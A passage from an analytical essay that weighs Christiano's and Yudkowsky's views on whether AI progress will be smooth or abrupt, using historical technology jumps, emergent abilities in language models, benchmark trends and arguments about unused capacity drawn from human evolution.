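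A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* similarly objects to all arguments of this kind, because one can draw any conclusion from history by choosing the technology, the period and the measure. For example, one could cite the Wright brothers to show that experts were too sceptical, or the lack of flying cars to show that they were too hopeful.

One way to fix a field's boundary in advance is to define the field by what customers want. Atlantic passengers want the fastest way across, by any means of transport. By that definition, the field had many competitors in 1919, and it still had a 351-year jump. Even the narrower contest to fly across had several competitors, drawn by a large cash prize from the *Daily Mail*. More competition might have led to an earlier first crossing, with a slower aeroplane and therefore a smaller jump, but the aeroplane would still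 have had to fly the whole way.

Christiano's answer doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. He grants that a new approach can improve faster than the old one and overtake it, but says the size of the jump depends on when people start using it. If they adopt it while it is still slightly worse than the old one, the best available product improves smoothly through the changeover. He expects that they usually will. They can't in cases like the ocean crossings, where the new approach is unusable for the task until it is already far better than the old one.

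Heavy investment also doesn't always keep competitors level. Yudkowsky mentioned Nvidia's lead in AI chips, and Christiano guessed that it wouldn't last, but Nvidia stayed dominant in the years that followed. This suggests that one company can keep an advantage even when the rewards for matching it are enormous, though a lasting lead is not the same as a jump.

### Ideas that researchers overlooked

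People who deliberately optimise a technology may still overlook useful changes. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo recalls that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, and adds that other sciences have had comparable oversights. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He also doubts that anyone who had not seen an example would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture. AI researchers have humans as an example, but Ngo notes that they still understand little about how human intelligence works.

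Ngo expects Christiano to reply that overlooked ideas seldom cause sharp jumps in important measures when someone finally takes them up. The return of neural networks gives this reply some support. AI Impacts estimates that AlexNet, a neural network that did extremely well in a 2012 image-labelling contest, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. But that trend was only two years long, so it is a weak baseline.

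Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are a better example for Ngo. Physicists had been finding ones that worked at gradually higher temperatures since 1911, though a theory from 1957 seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor among ceramics, an unexpected kind of material, 26 years ahead of the trend. The following year a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record temperature rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year before this second discovery and 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

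This change of pace is typical. By Grace's count, the rate of progress changed fairly sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. For example, the first ceramic came about a year before a much larger advance.

Shah replies to Ngo that the target of a search matters more than the skill of the searchers. He also finds it odd to blame jumps on incompetence, since better understanding leads to more fundamental insights, which can cause jumps, as he thinks happened with nuclear weapons. Ngo agrees that people incapable of big breakthroughs wouldn't produce any, but he worries about people who are clever enough to make one but spend a long time looking in the wrong direction.

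The history of superconductors fits Ngo's description. Physicists were rightly aiming for higher temperatures, and the record jumped because they had been looking at the wrong materials. Shah is probably right that a change of target can cause a jump even when nobody has overlooked anything, but evidently a jump can also happen when the target was right all along.

Ngo also questions how much we can learn about AI from most other technologies. Computing power has been getting exponentially cheaper, so an overlooked idea may bring a larger gain the later someone finds it. He would rather look at fields that depend directly on another resource whose cost has fallen exponentially, such as DNA sequencing. AI Impacts did not choose its trends with this in mind.

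## Machine learning: what developers optimise and what jumps

Training algorithms improve a score, while developers keep the models they find most useful. Christiano's prediction of steady progress is about the developers' choices, so his argument holds only if abrupt changes within a single model's training even out before they reach the best available AI. Much of the evidence comes from language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

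### What the algorithm improves and what developers want

For most of its training, a language model practises predicting text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The algorithm tries to reduce the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is 1.39. At 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Developers train the model to lower its average loss over a huge amount of text. Later in training, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts set tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earned a reward.

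The pressure to improve a skill can change during training even though the target stays the same. At first, a model might reduce its loss most by learning spelling and common phrases, while better arithmetic would hardly help. Once it has learned these easier patterns, mistakes in arithmetic make up more of the remaining loss, and the algorithm may start to improve arithmetic quickly. Similarly, an ape gained little from being better at copying when its neighbours knew nothing worth copying. From the start, however, developers wanted models that could do arithmetic. They can test each new model for it, add suitable examples to the training text or try another method. Christiano therefore sees no reason for a sudden change in what the algorithm favours to cause a sudden change in what the whole field favours.

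Ngo replies in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that developers may want an ability without being able to train for it. Engineers in most fields design their products in detail, whereas AI researchers leave most of the details to the training algorithm and understand little of what it does. They may be unable to give the model good feedback, build the right environments for it to learn in, or make several AIs interact in the right way. Ngo calls the result capabilities misspecification, meaning that the training target only approximates the abilities developers want, so training produces different ones. The researchers had the same problem when they tried to breed flies for learning and changed the flies' climbing instead.

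Ngo thinks developers might build general AI by optimising the most easily measured tasks that seem to need intelligence and hoping the skills generalise, as happened with GPT-3. In that case, wanting useful AI would do little to prevent a jump. He accepts that misspecification may not yet have affected the field as a whole, but says the same is true of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, which many people expect to become a bigger problem as systems become more general. He also allows that simple tasks in simple environments might be enough to produce general AI, which would make misspecification less important.

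Misspecification doesn't cause a jump by itself, because a poor target may only make an ability improve slowly. A jump requires that something hold the ability back for a while and that this obstacle then be removed, for instance when somebody finds a better target.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

The average loss of language models falls smoothly and predictably as they get larger, but performance on particular tasks often improves less evenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models below a certain size perform at chance level and larger ones perform well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples. Many people took such abilities as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

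Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness came largely from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will succeed on 0.1 per cent of questions. If its per-token accuracy rises to 80 per cent, it will succeed on 11 per cent of questions, and at 95 per cent it will succeed on 60 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to an ape that has to copy a skill with ten steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the jumps disappeared.

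This is less reassuring than it looks, because customers may care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with ten necessary steps is of little use if one is wrong, unless somebody can find and correct the mistake. Researchers could then use the smooth trend in the underlying probabilities to help forecast the jump, but usefulness itself wouldn't rise smoothly.

Later research also found jumps that aren't caused by the scoring method. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports studies in which jumps persisted when performance was measured on a continuous scale. In some of this work, a model stays at chance level on a difficult task until its loss falls below a critical value, and then improves steadily. Loss predicts these changes better than the number of parameters does.

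Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck matters too. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values. At many sizes the models fell into two groups: some added the 40-digit numbers well and others failed badly. The two groups also appeared on a continuous measure based on loss.

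As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually, as did the average score. The exception was that no model with fewer than three layers (successive stages of processing) could handle the longer additions, while some with three layers did so very well. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily misjudge it.

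Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They randomised part of it in 80 ways, then continued training each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10 per cent the versions split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all 80 scored around or above random guessing. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10 per cent.

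These results give some support to Christiano's distinction between one model and the field. Each model does jump, but the average over many models rises more smoothly. However, only a few companies train the largest models, and they can't afford to train hundreds of copies. If such jumps do average out at the frontier, it must be mainly because different skills appear at different times.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at what happens inside a model when a skill appears. They studied models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size, using copies the developers had saved during training. In one test, a model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes.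 The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next, at a different point for each seed.

The skill depended on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. The model needed one head that had learned to look at the previous token and another that could find the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from a later copy of the model to the one saved just before the jump, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance. The need for both heads resembles Yudkowsky's point that selection can't strongly favour a gene that depends on another until the other is common. As training went on, the algorithm could usefully improve different things, even though its target stayed the same.

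Another of their experiments suggests how smooth loss and sudden skills can go together. A tiny model had to work out 16 binary digits, each depending on three digits of the input. Its total loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell sharply, and the fall they examined came when the model learned the rule for one more digit. Models trained with different random seeds learned the digits in different orders. The steps are easy to see with only 16 rules, but a language model learns so many patterns that its steps could easily blur into a smooth curve. But the models in these experiments are hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, so they can't show how large the steps are in current systems.

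### The switch to reasoning models in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason, and other companies soon did the same. Part of the training now rewarded models for solving problems rather than for predicting what people had written. This seems to have changed the algorithm's target but not the developers', who had already wanted models that could reason. In Ngo's terms, they had found a way to specify more of what they wanted.

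If a shift at this level can speed up the whole field, it should show in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests. The table lists some of the models that led the index.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
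| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90 per cent acceleration. This is mainly a change of slope, but the best score also rose unusually fast in late 2024, gaining 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. AI Impacts' formula for the size of a jump gives 12.7/8 − 0.5, or about 1.1 years of progress at the earlier rate. That is far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, although a year is a long time in this field.

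The acceleration is dated to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, which suggests that reasoning models do not explain all of it. However, that date may be too early if the real data contain a step, because a fitted line with a single bend has to start climbing before the step to pass near the points after it. The slope before the bend is also uncertain, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that the best score hardly moved for nearly a year, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130.

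Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For three of the measures, a pair of straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the evidence for a sharp break isn't conclusive.

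The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on this test showed no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, but adds that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers had explicitly targeted these fields, and a computer can easily check answers in them. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

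Among models without this kind of reasoning, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier since September 2024. If the frontier would have risen at the slower rate without reasoning models, they account for all of the acceleration. That probably overstates their effect, because companies moved their best researchers and much of their money to the new approach, leaving less for the old one. Even if reasoning models explain most of the acceleration, the new target may not be the cause. Companies also began to use more computing power for each answer, and a model that writes more before answering uses more of it. Epoch AI notes that these changes happened within a few months of each other.

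So a change in what the algorithm optimises probably sped up the field, which fits Ngo's view better than Christiano's statement that nothing like evolution's shift would happen to AI projects. But competition limited the leader's advantage, much as Christiano would expect. Four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than o1-preview and only three points below o1. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that from February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The gains from one leader to the next have also become smaller.

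### Why one test jumps when the average doesn't

Results on single tests look far more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The April revision of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored 0.50 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent the same day with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI, but the lower score is the fair comparison.

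A standard model of test results shows how steady progress could produce such a leap. For its index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI assumes that

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Let *a* be 1. A model four units below the difficulty of the question then has about a 2 per cent chance, one at the same level has 50 per cent, and one four units above has 98 per cent. If ability rises by one unit a month, the score climbs from 12 to 88 per cent in only four months.

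On this scale, the three ARC-AGI-3 scores correspond to abilities 5.3 units below the test's difficulty, 0.8 below it and 0.5 above it. Ability therefore rose by 4.5 units in the about four months to 24 July and by 1.3 in the six weeks to 3 September, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three points can't establish a trend, and an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't simply a share of right answers, so the calculation shows only that the score can jump without a jump in ability.

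It would help to know how hard developers had worked on this test. OpenAI advertised the result when it launched GPT-6 Astra, so it clearly cared about the score, but we don't know how much it had trained the model on similar games. If developers did target the test, then a measure people were optimising rose from almost nothing to more than 60 per cent in six months, though usefulness could still have risen steadily. If they didn't, the jump fits Christiano's rule, since he expects neglected measures to leap. But the models would then have become good at learning unfamiliar games as a side effect of other training, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a dangerous system might first excel at tasks few people were testing.

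An average of many tests can hide jumps like this one. In an index that averages 40 tests, the best score on each test might go from 0 to 100 in a single month. If a different test jumps each month, the index rises by a steady 2.5 points a month, but if ten jump in the same month, it rises by 25. A smooth index therefore shows that not too many abilities jump together, though each one may still improve suddenly.

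Equal gains on a composite score may also not be equal gains in capability. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions determine how far apart the scores are. Existing AI models also influence which tests people write, because a test that all models pass, or all fail, is of little use for comparing them. A straight line on the index could therefore correspond to accelerating or slowing progress in what people can do with AI.

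METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid this problem by measuring progress in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model succeeds at on half its attempts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024, after the first reasoning models came out.

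METR's time horizon can no longer show whether progress is jumping, because METR has too few long tasks. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that could work alone for 20 hours and one that could work for 200 might both succeed at nearly all of METR's tasks.

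### The forecasts of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's recently released model for writing code. Christiano thought it was a much improved demonstration but still not useful. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and thought they would speed up programming very significantly before AI transformed the world. He suggested that income from Codex might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

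Yudkowsky declined to predict a path. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet against the path Christiano had described. Christiano wanted to bet on whether value would exceed some level, because a big jump in value would surprise him but a failure to earn money would not. Yudkowsky also warned that income might understate progress, since competition could keep prices low even if the tools became much more valuable.

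Christiano's figure was far too low. An income of $10 million in 2021 that doubled every year would reach $320 million in 2026. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic, which develops coding assistants, was taking in more than $65 billion a year, over 200 times as much. Even if only 1 per cent of that came from coding, this one company would earn $650 million from it, about twice the forecast. The comparison is loose, since Christiano was talking about one product and gave his figure as a rough illustration.

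One company's total income on one date doesn't show whether coding assistants gained value in small steps. Even income that grows tenfold every year can grow smoothly. The result also falls within the range that Yudkowsky allowed, but almost any result would have, so it does little to support his forecast.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one clear test, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent, and gave only 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem. He recorded Yudkowsky's probability of a gold medal as at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results. The prediction market on the question later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

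Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit for having given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. Somebody who had trusted the two men equally might then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this much too large a change after so little work on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Christiano also expected that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because the result would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the slow, smooth growth of models.

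But he didn't think the bet was much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Companies had invested little in proving theorems by machine, and there was hardly any earlier trend to compare the result with. The path to gold wasn't especially abrupt either, since an AI had reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024. Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which is a different mistake from wrongly expecting progress to be continuous.

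### Results that would favour one view

Much of what has happened since 2021 fits both views, because Christiano allows for sudden skills in single models and Yudkowsky allows for ordinary economic growth until AI abruptly ends it.

Jumps that coincide across tasks would be more informative. If AI has a general core like the one Yudkowsky thinks our ancestors stumbled on, a system that found it should improve at many unrelated tasks at once, including tasks its developers had ignored. The 2024 acceleration doesn't look much like this, because it was clearest in mathematics and programming, which developers had targeted, and absent from WeirdML. ARC-AGI-3 might be a better candidate, but it would be stronger evidence if models that had never practised similar games improved on other unfamiliar tasks by a similar amount at the same time.

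The size and length of a leader's advantage also matter. Christiano doesn't expect products earning $100 billion a year to appear without warning. Strong evidence against his view would be such a product appearing with no weaker forerunner in a field where many companies had already spent heavily, or a lead that well-funded rivals couldn't close within a year or two. The short leads on Epoch AI's index support his view so far, but the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it may miss a powerful prototype that a company keeps private.

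Christiano expects AI systems to take over AI research gradually. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all the research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. If AI systems did nearly all of it for several years while progress merely sped up, his prediction of a sudden break would be hard to defend.

Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this was compatible with his own view, but that such growth, if it clearly came from AI rather than recovery from a pandemic, would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. They found it harder to identify an early sign that would favour Yudkowsky, who suggested that Christiano might be able to declare him right six months before the end.

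## Unused capacity and what the argument implies about it

An overhang is existing capacity that current methods do not use. Christiano's argument implies that apes had one, because he thinks simple changes could have made them much better at culture long before selection favoured those changes. If AI systems have a similar overhang, whoever finds a way to use it could make a lot of progress at once. Developers who want useful systems have a strong incentive to look for it, but they can only use what they notice and know how to exploit.

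### Hardware, data and latent ability

Most writers on AI use the word "overhang" for computing hardware, but they don't agree on what it means. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when somebody develops the software for one. A great many copies of the first powerful system could then run almost immediately. If the software came first, while the hardware was still expensive, powerful systems would stay rare for a while. *Computing Overhang* instead applies the term when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

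*taboo compute overhang* reports an informal poll of friends, who defined "compute overhang" in several ways. The most common definition was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this useless because how much hardware is enough depends on how good the algorithms are. It proposes instead that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A commenter also distinguishes the overhang before the first AGI from the one after it. The earlier overhang exists if a new algorithm could lead to AGI before training runs have reached the largest attainable size. The later one is the gap between how much intelligence the first AGI gets from its computing power and how much a better design could get from the same amount.

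Some hardware overhang seems almost unavoidable, because training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 graphics processors for training but can run on about eight. If so, the machines that trained it could have run about 1,250 copies once training ended.

Data can also go unused. Before language models, no AI could learn much from the enormous amount of text on the internet. A third form of overhang is latent ability, which is what a trained system could do if prompted differently or trained a little further. Belyaev's tame foxes may be an example from biology, since the cubs could follow human gestures once they no longer feared people, perhaps without any new mental ability. The reasoning models of 2024 may also have drawn on latent ability, but developers were also using more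 computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the ability was already there.

### Brains with little to learn

The human brain had an overhang of both hardware and latent ability. People with brains at least as large as ours lived through the last ice ages without farming or writing. A child from that time who grew up in a modern city could presumably learn to read, and perhaps to program a computer, with the brain she was born with. Her own people lacked data, in the form of knowledge that earlier generations had built up and could pass on.

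Selection had shaped these brains for foraging, toolmaking and living with other people. Once culture gave people more to learn, the same brains could support far more technology without new genes having to spread.

Direct selection for culture would probably have left less capacity unused. In the earlier example with Lande's equation, foraging had reached 100 by the time selection shifted, while culture had reached only 10. If selection had favoured culture from the start, apes would have begun using their abilities for culture while those abilities were still modest. AI developers are closer to this case of direct selection, because an idle data centre loses money every day and a company that suspects its model has an untapped skill can test for it.

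### Pope's account of the human leap

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human overhang came from something that has no counterpart in AI training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses the fear that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable in many fields at once, just as the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People with this fear often cite human evolution as a precedent.

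His account begins with an ordinary animal species. Over their lives, the brains of one generation together go through many billions of steps of learning. When the animals die, nearly all of that learning is lost, and the species keeps only a slight change in how common various genes are. Humans differ because they pass on some of what they learn through culture, so each generation starts with better material to learn from than the last.

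Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. He calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn entered the permanent stock of knowledge.

These numbers compare steps, not the amount of useful information in each step. Taken literally, they imply that culture overtakes genetic evolution once a species keeps about one part in a billion of what it learns. Almost any animal that accumulates knowledge would pass that point, so the figures probably exaggerate the difference. The qualitative claim is much easier to accept, because a person can learn in an afternoon something that selection would need many generations to build into the genes.

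On this account, brains got smoothly better at learning as they grew, with no sudden jump. The improvement mattered little at first because each brain's knowledge was lost at death. When culture removed that bottleneck, progress sped up enormously. Pope argues that forecasts of what larger AI models will do should be based on the smooth improvement in brains, because the bottleneck was specific to evolution.

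To reproduce what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to run a training process with two levels. An outer process would choose the design of a learner, and the learner would take about a billion steps for each outer step. After each outer step, the developer would delete the learner and everything it had learned. No sensible company would do this, because it wastes almost all the computing power. Developers instead put most of their effort into one large training run. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some aspects of the final model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final run.

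Researchers have tried two-level training on a small scale. Pope mentions a method that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer loop. He estimates that the ratio for humans is about a billion. A later study found that the method worked about as well with almost all of the inner loop removed.

AI companies usually train each new model from scratch, so they do throw away what earlier models learned. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so the earlier models would add little even if developers could reuse them perfectly. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together used about 11 per cent as much as the newest. If each uses four times as much, the figure is about 33 per cent. Gains of that size would help, but they could not cause anything like the human leap.

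Pope reaches a conclusion similar to Christiano's, but for a different reason. Christiano argues that selection was favouring the wrong things, while Pope argues that what each animal learned would have been lost when it died even if selection had favoured intelligence from the beginning. Pope's explanation of the human leap is close to the threshold explanation, because in it progress speeds up sharply once a species can pass on enough of what it knows. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether AI has a similar threshold ahead of it.

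Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems might contribute to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also collect their own training data, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments faster than human scientists could. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly produce a system that learns many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

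### Human culture as training data

A related argument starts from the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which attributes much of the difference between humans and apes to learning from others. Early apes were in a trap like Boyd and Richerson's valley. They copied too poorly to build up skills worth copying, and without such skills, evolution did not favor better copying.

The first ape able to copy others had nobody useful to copy. Language models never faced this trap, because people had already written down an enormous amount of what they know, and the first large language model had most of the internet to learn from. From the start, training has therefore rewarded skill at learning from human culture. The amount of human knowledge also changes little during a model's development, at least until AI systems begin to add to it substantially. If a shift from scarce to abundant culture caused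 the human jump, AI development has already skipped that shift.

The argument doesn't guarantee smooth progress. A model may have the data for a skill long before it can use them, as happened with the small models that suddenly learned to copy a repeated sequence. Sources other than text, such as video, robots' movements and the results of experiments, could also give AI systems something new to learn, and one of them might be as important as farming was for people. Ngo suggested in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that language might be the key ingredient for general intelligence, but expected language models to run short of data fairly soon. A shortage would encourage developers to look for these other sources, and one of them could abruptly improve their models.

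### Doubts about what culture changed

Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which prompted Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, to respond with *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. The response places Pope's reading of evolutionary history somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals pass things on outside their genes in many ways. Parents teach, youngsters imitate, mothers affect their offspring through conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Since evolution produced so many of these channels, Kulveit thinks it odd that it would not have widened them if the benefit were enormous.

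Kulveit thinks monkeys can absorb a lot of information by watching. He takes as evidence their mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and which make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in some parts of its cortex. That is a lot to infer from when cells fire, especially as capuchin monkeys failed to learn by watching in the studies that Boyd and Richerson mention. Another critic of his response adds that mirror neurons would at most help a monkey learn how to do something, not why it works, and that none of the other channels comes close to complex speech.

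Kulveit suggests instead that our ancestors already passed on as much as was worthwhile before something else made learning more valuable. The change might have been fire, easier cooperation or symbolic language. It might also have been culture itself, once ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out and so became a second evolutionary process. This resembles Christiano's explanation, since a change in circumstances would have strengthened selection for learning.

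He also imagines a world where any ancestor who recites exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Everyone had long been able to recite the spell, but nobody knew the words. When somebody finds them, progress jumps even though brains and ways of passing on knowledge stay the same. If the human leap happened this way, Pope has identified the wrong bottleneck, and a similar discovery might be possible in AI.

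Studying living people won't easily show whether our ancestors had unused capacity. Human genes have been adapting to culture for roughly ten thousand generations, so a trait that makes us unusual today may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Kulveit compares drawing conclusions about our ancestors from living people to inferring from chihuahuas that their wolf ancestors had a large unused capacity for harmlessness.

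Pope claims that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts of AI if we understand the human leap and if its mechanism is absent from AI. Kulveit's case against the first condition is strong, so Pope's title claims too much, but a narrower version of the argument still holds. AI companies don't discard a billion steps of learning for every one they keep, so any part of the human leap that came from ending such a loss would not happen again with AI.

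Farming is also hard to explain on Pope's account. A commenter on his essay counts at least two human leaps, one when people became much more capable than other hominins and another when farming societies became much more capable than everyone else. Pope's account might explain the first, but people had been passing on knowledge for tens of thousands of years before the second. Another commenter, replying to Kulveit, considers farming the better candidate for a sharp turn and notes that it began independently in six places. Knowledge and population may simply have grown slowly until farming became practical. Even if so, people evidently still had a great deal of unused capacity long after culture began to accumulate, so removing one bottleneck doesn't necessarily use up an overhang.

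AI may have other unused capacities. Kulveit's example is that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new conversation, the explanation is no longer available to the model. This resembles the way an animal's learning dies with it, although some of what is lost can survive because companies already train later models on what earlier ones produced. Kulveit also mentions a report by Eric Drexler, who argues that exchanging knowledge in human language is inefficient for AI systems. One model can now teach another by writing a huge number of examples for it to train on. A format better suited to AI systems might make this much more efficient, though nobody knows by how much.

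### When delay makes an insight more powerful

Ngo's worry about overlooked ideas is more serious if those ideas become more powerful while they go unused. In AI, that depends on how ideas interact with computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

If insight and computing power are substitutes, an insight matters less when there is more computing power, so steady hardware growth keeps progress smoother even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, an insight matters more when there is more computing power, so a late discovery brings a larger jump in progress.

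Suppose, using invented numbers, that output equals computing power to the power of 0.25. We can compare an insight that increases this exponent to 0.5 with one that adds 90 to output regardless of computing power.

| Computing power | Output before the insight | After an insight that raises the exponent | After an insight that adds 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ units | 10 | 100 (10 times as much) | 100 (10 times as much) |
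| 10⁸ units | 100 | 10,000 (100 times as much) | 190 (1.9 times as much) |

If computing power grows fourfold a year, it takes about 6.6 years to go from 10⁴ to 10⁸ units. Output grows by about 41 per cent a year at the old exponent. The early discovery of the complementary insight raises output as much as 6.6 years of ordinary progress would, and the late discovery as much as about 13.3 years would. Everyone in the example was trying to increase output the whole time, so an overhang can build up while a necessary idea is missing, even if the target stays constant.

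Ngo guesses that AI used to be in the first situation, when researchers wrote a lot of specialised knowledge into their programs and so needed less computing power. Researchers now rely on general methods that improve with scale, which makes the second situation more plausible. He is very uncertain about this, and no later test seems to have settled the question.

The size of the jump also depends on researchers finding the whole insight at once. Suppose they find it in five parts, each of which raises the exponent by 0.05. At 10⁸ units, each part multiplies output by about 2.5, and all five together still multiply it by 100. If the discoveries came a few months apart, takeoff would be fast but continuous.

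Some technologies do need several ideas together. According to AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, most new generations of optical cables required one significant change, but the fourth required three at once. Although engineers wanted better cables throughout, progress stalled until they had all three, then rapidly caught up with the old trend.

### Could an easy, powerful ingredient stay unused?

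Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects an extreme version of this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure. The design has to fit in a rather small genome, yet people have used it, unchanged, to invent both farming and rockets.

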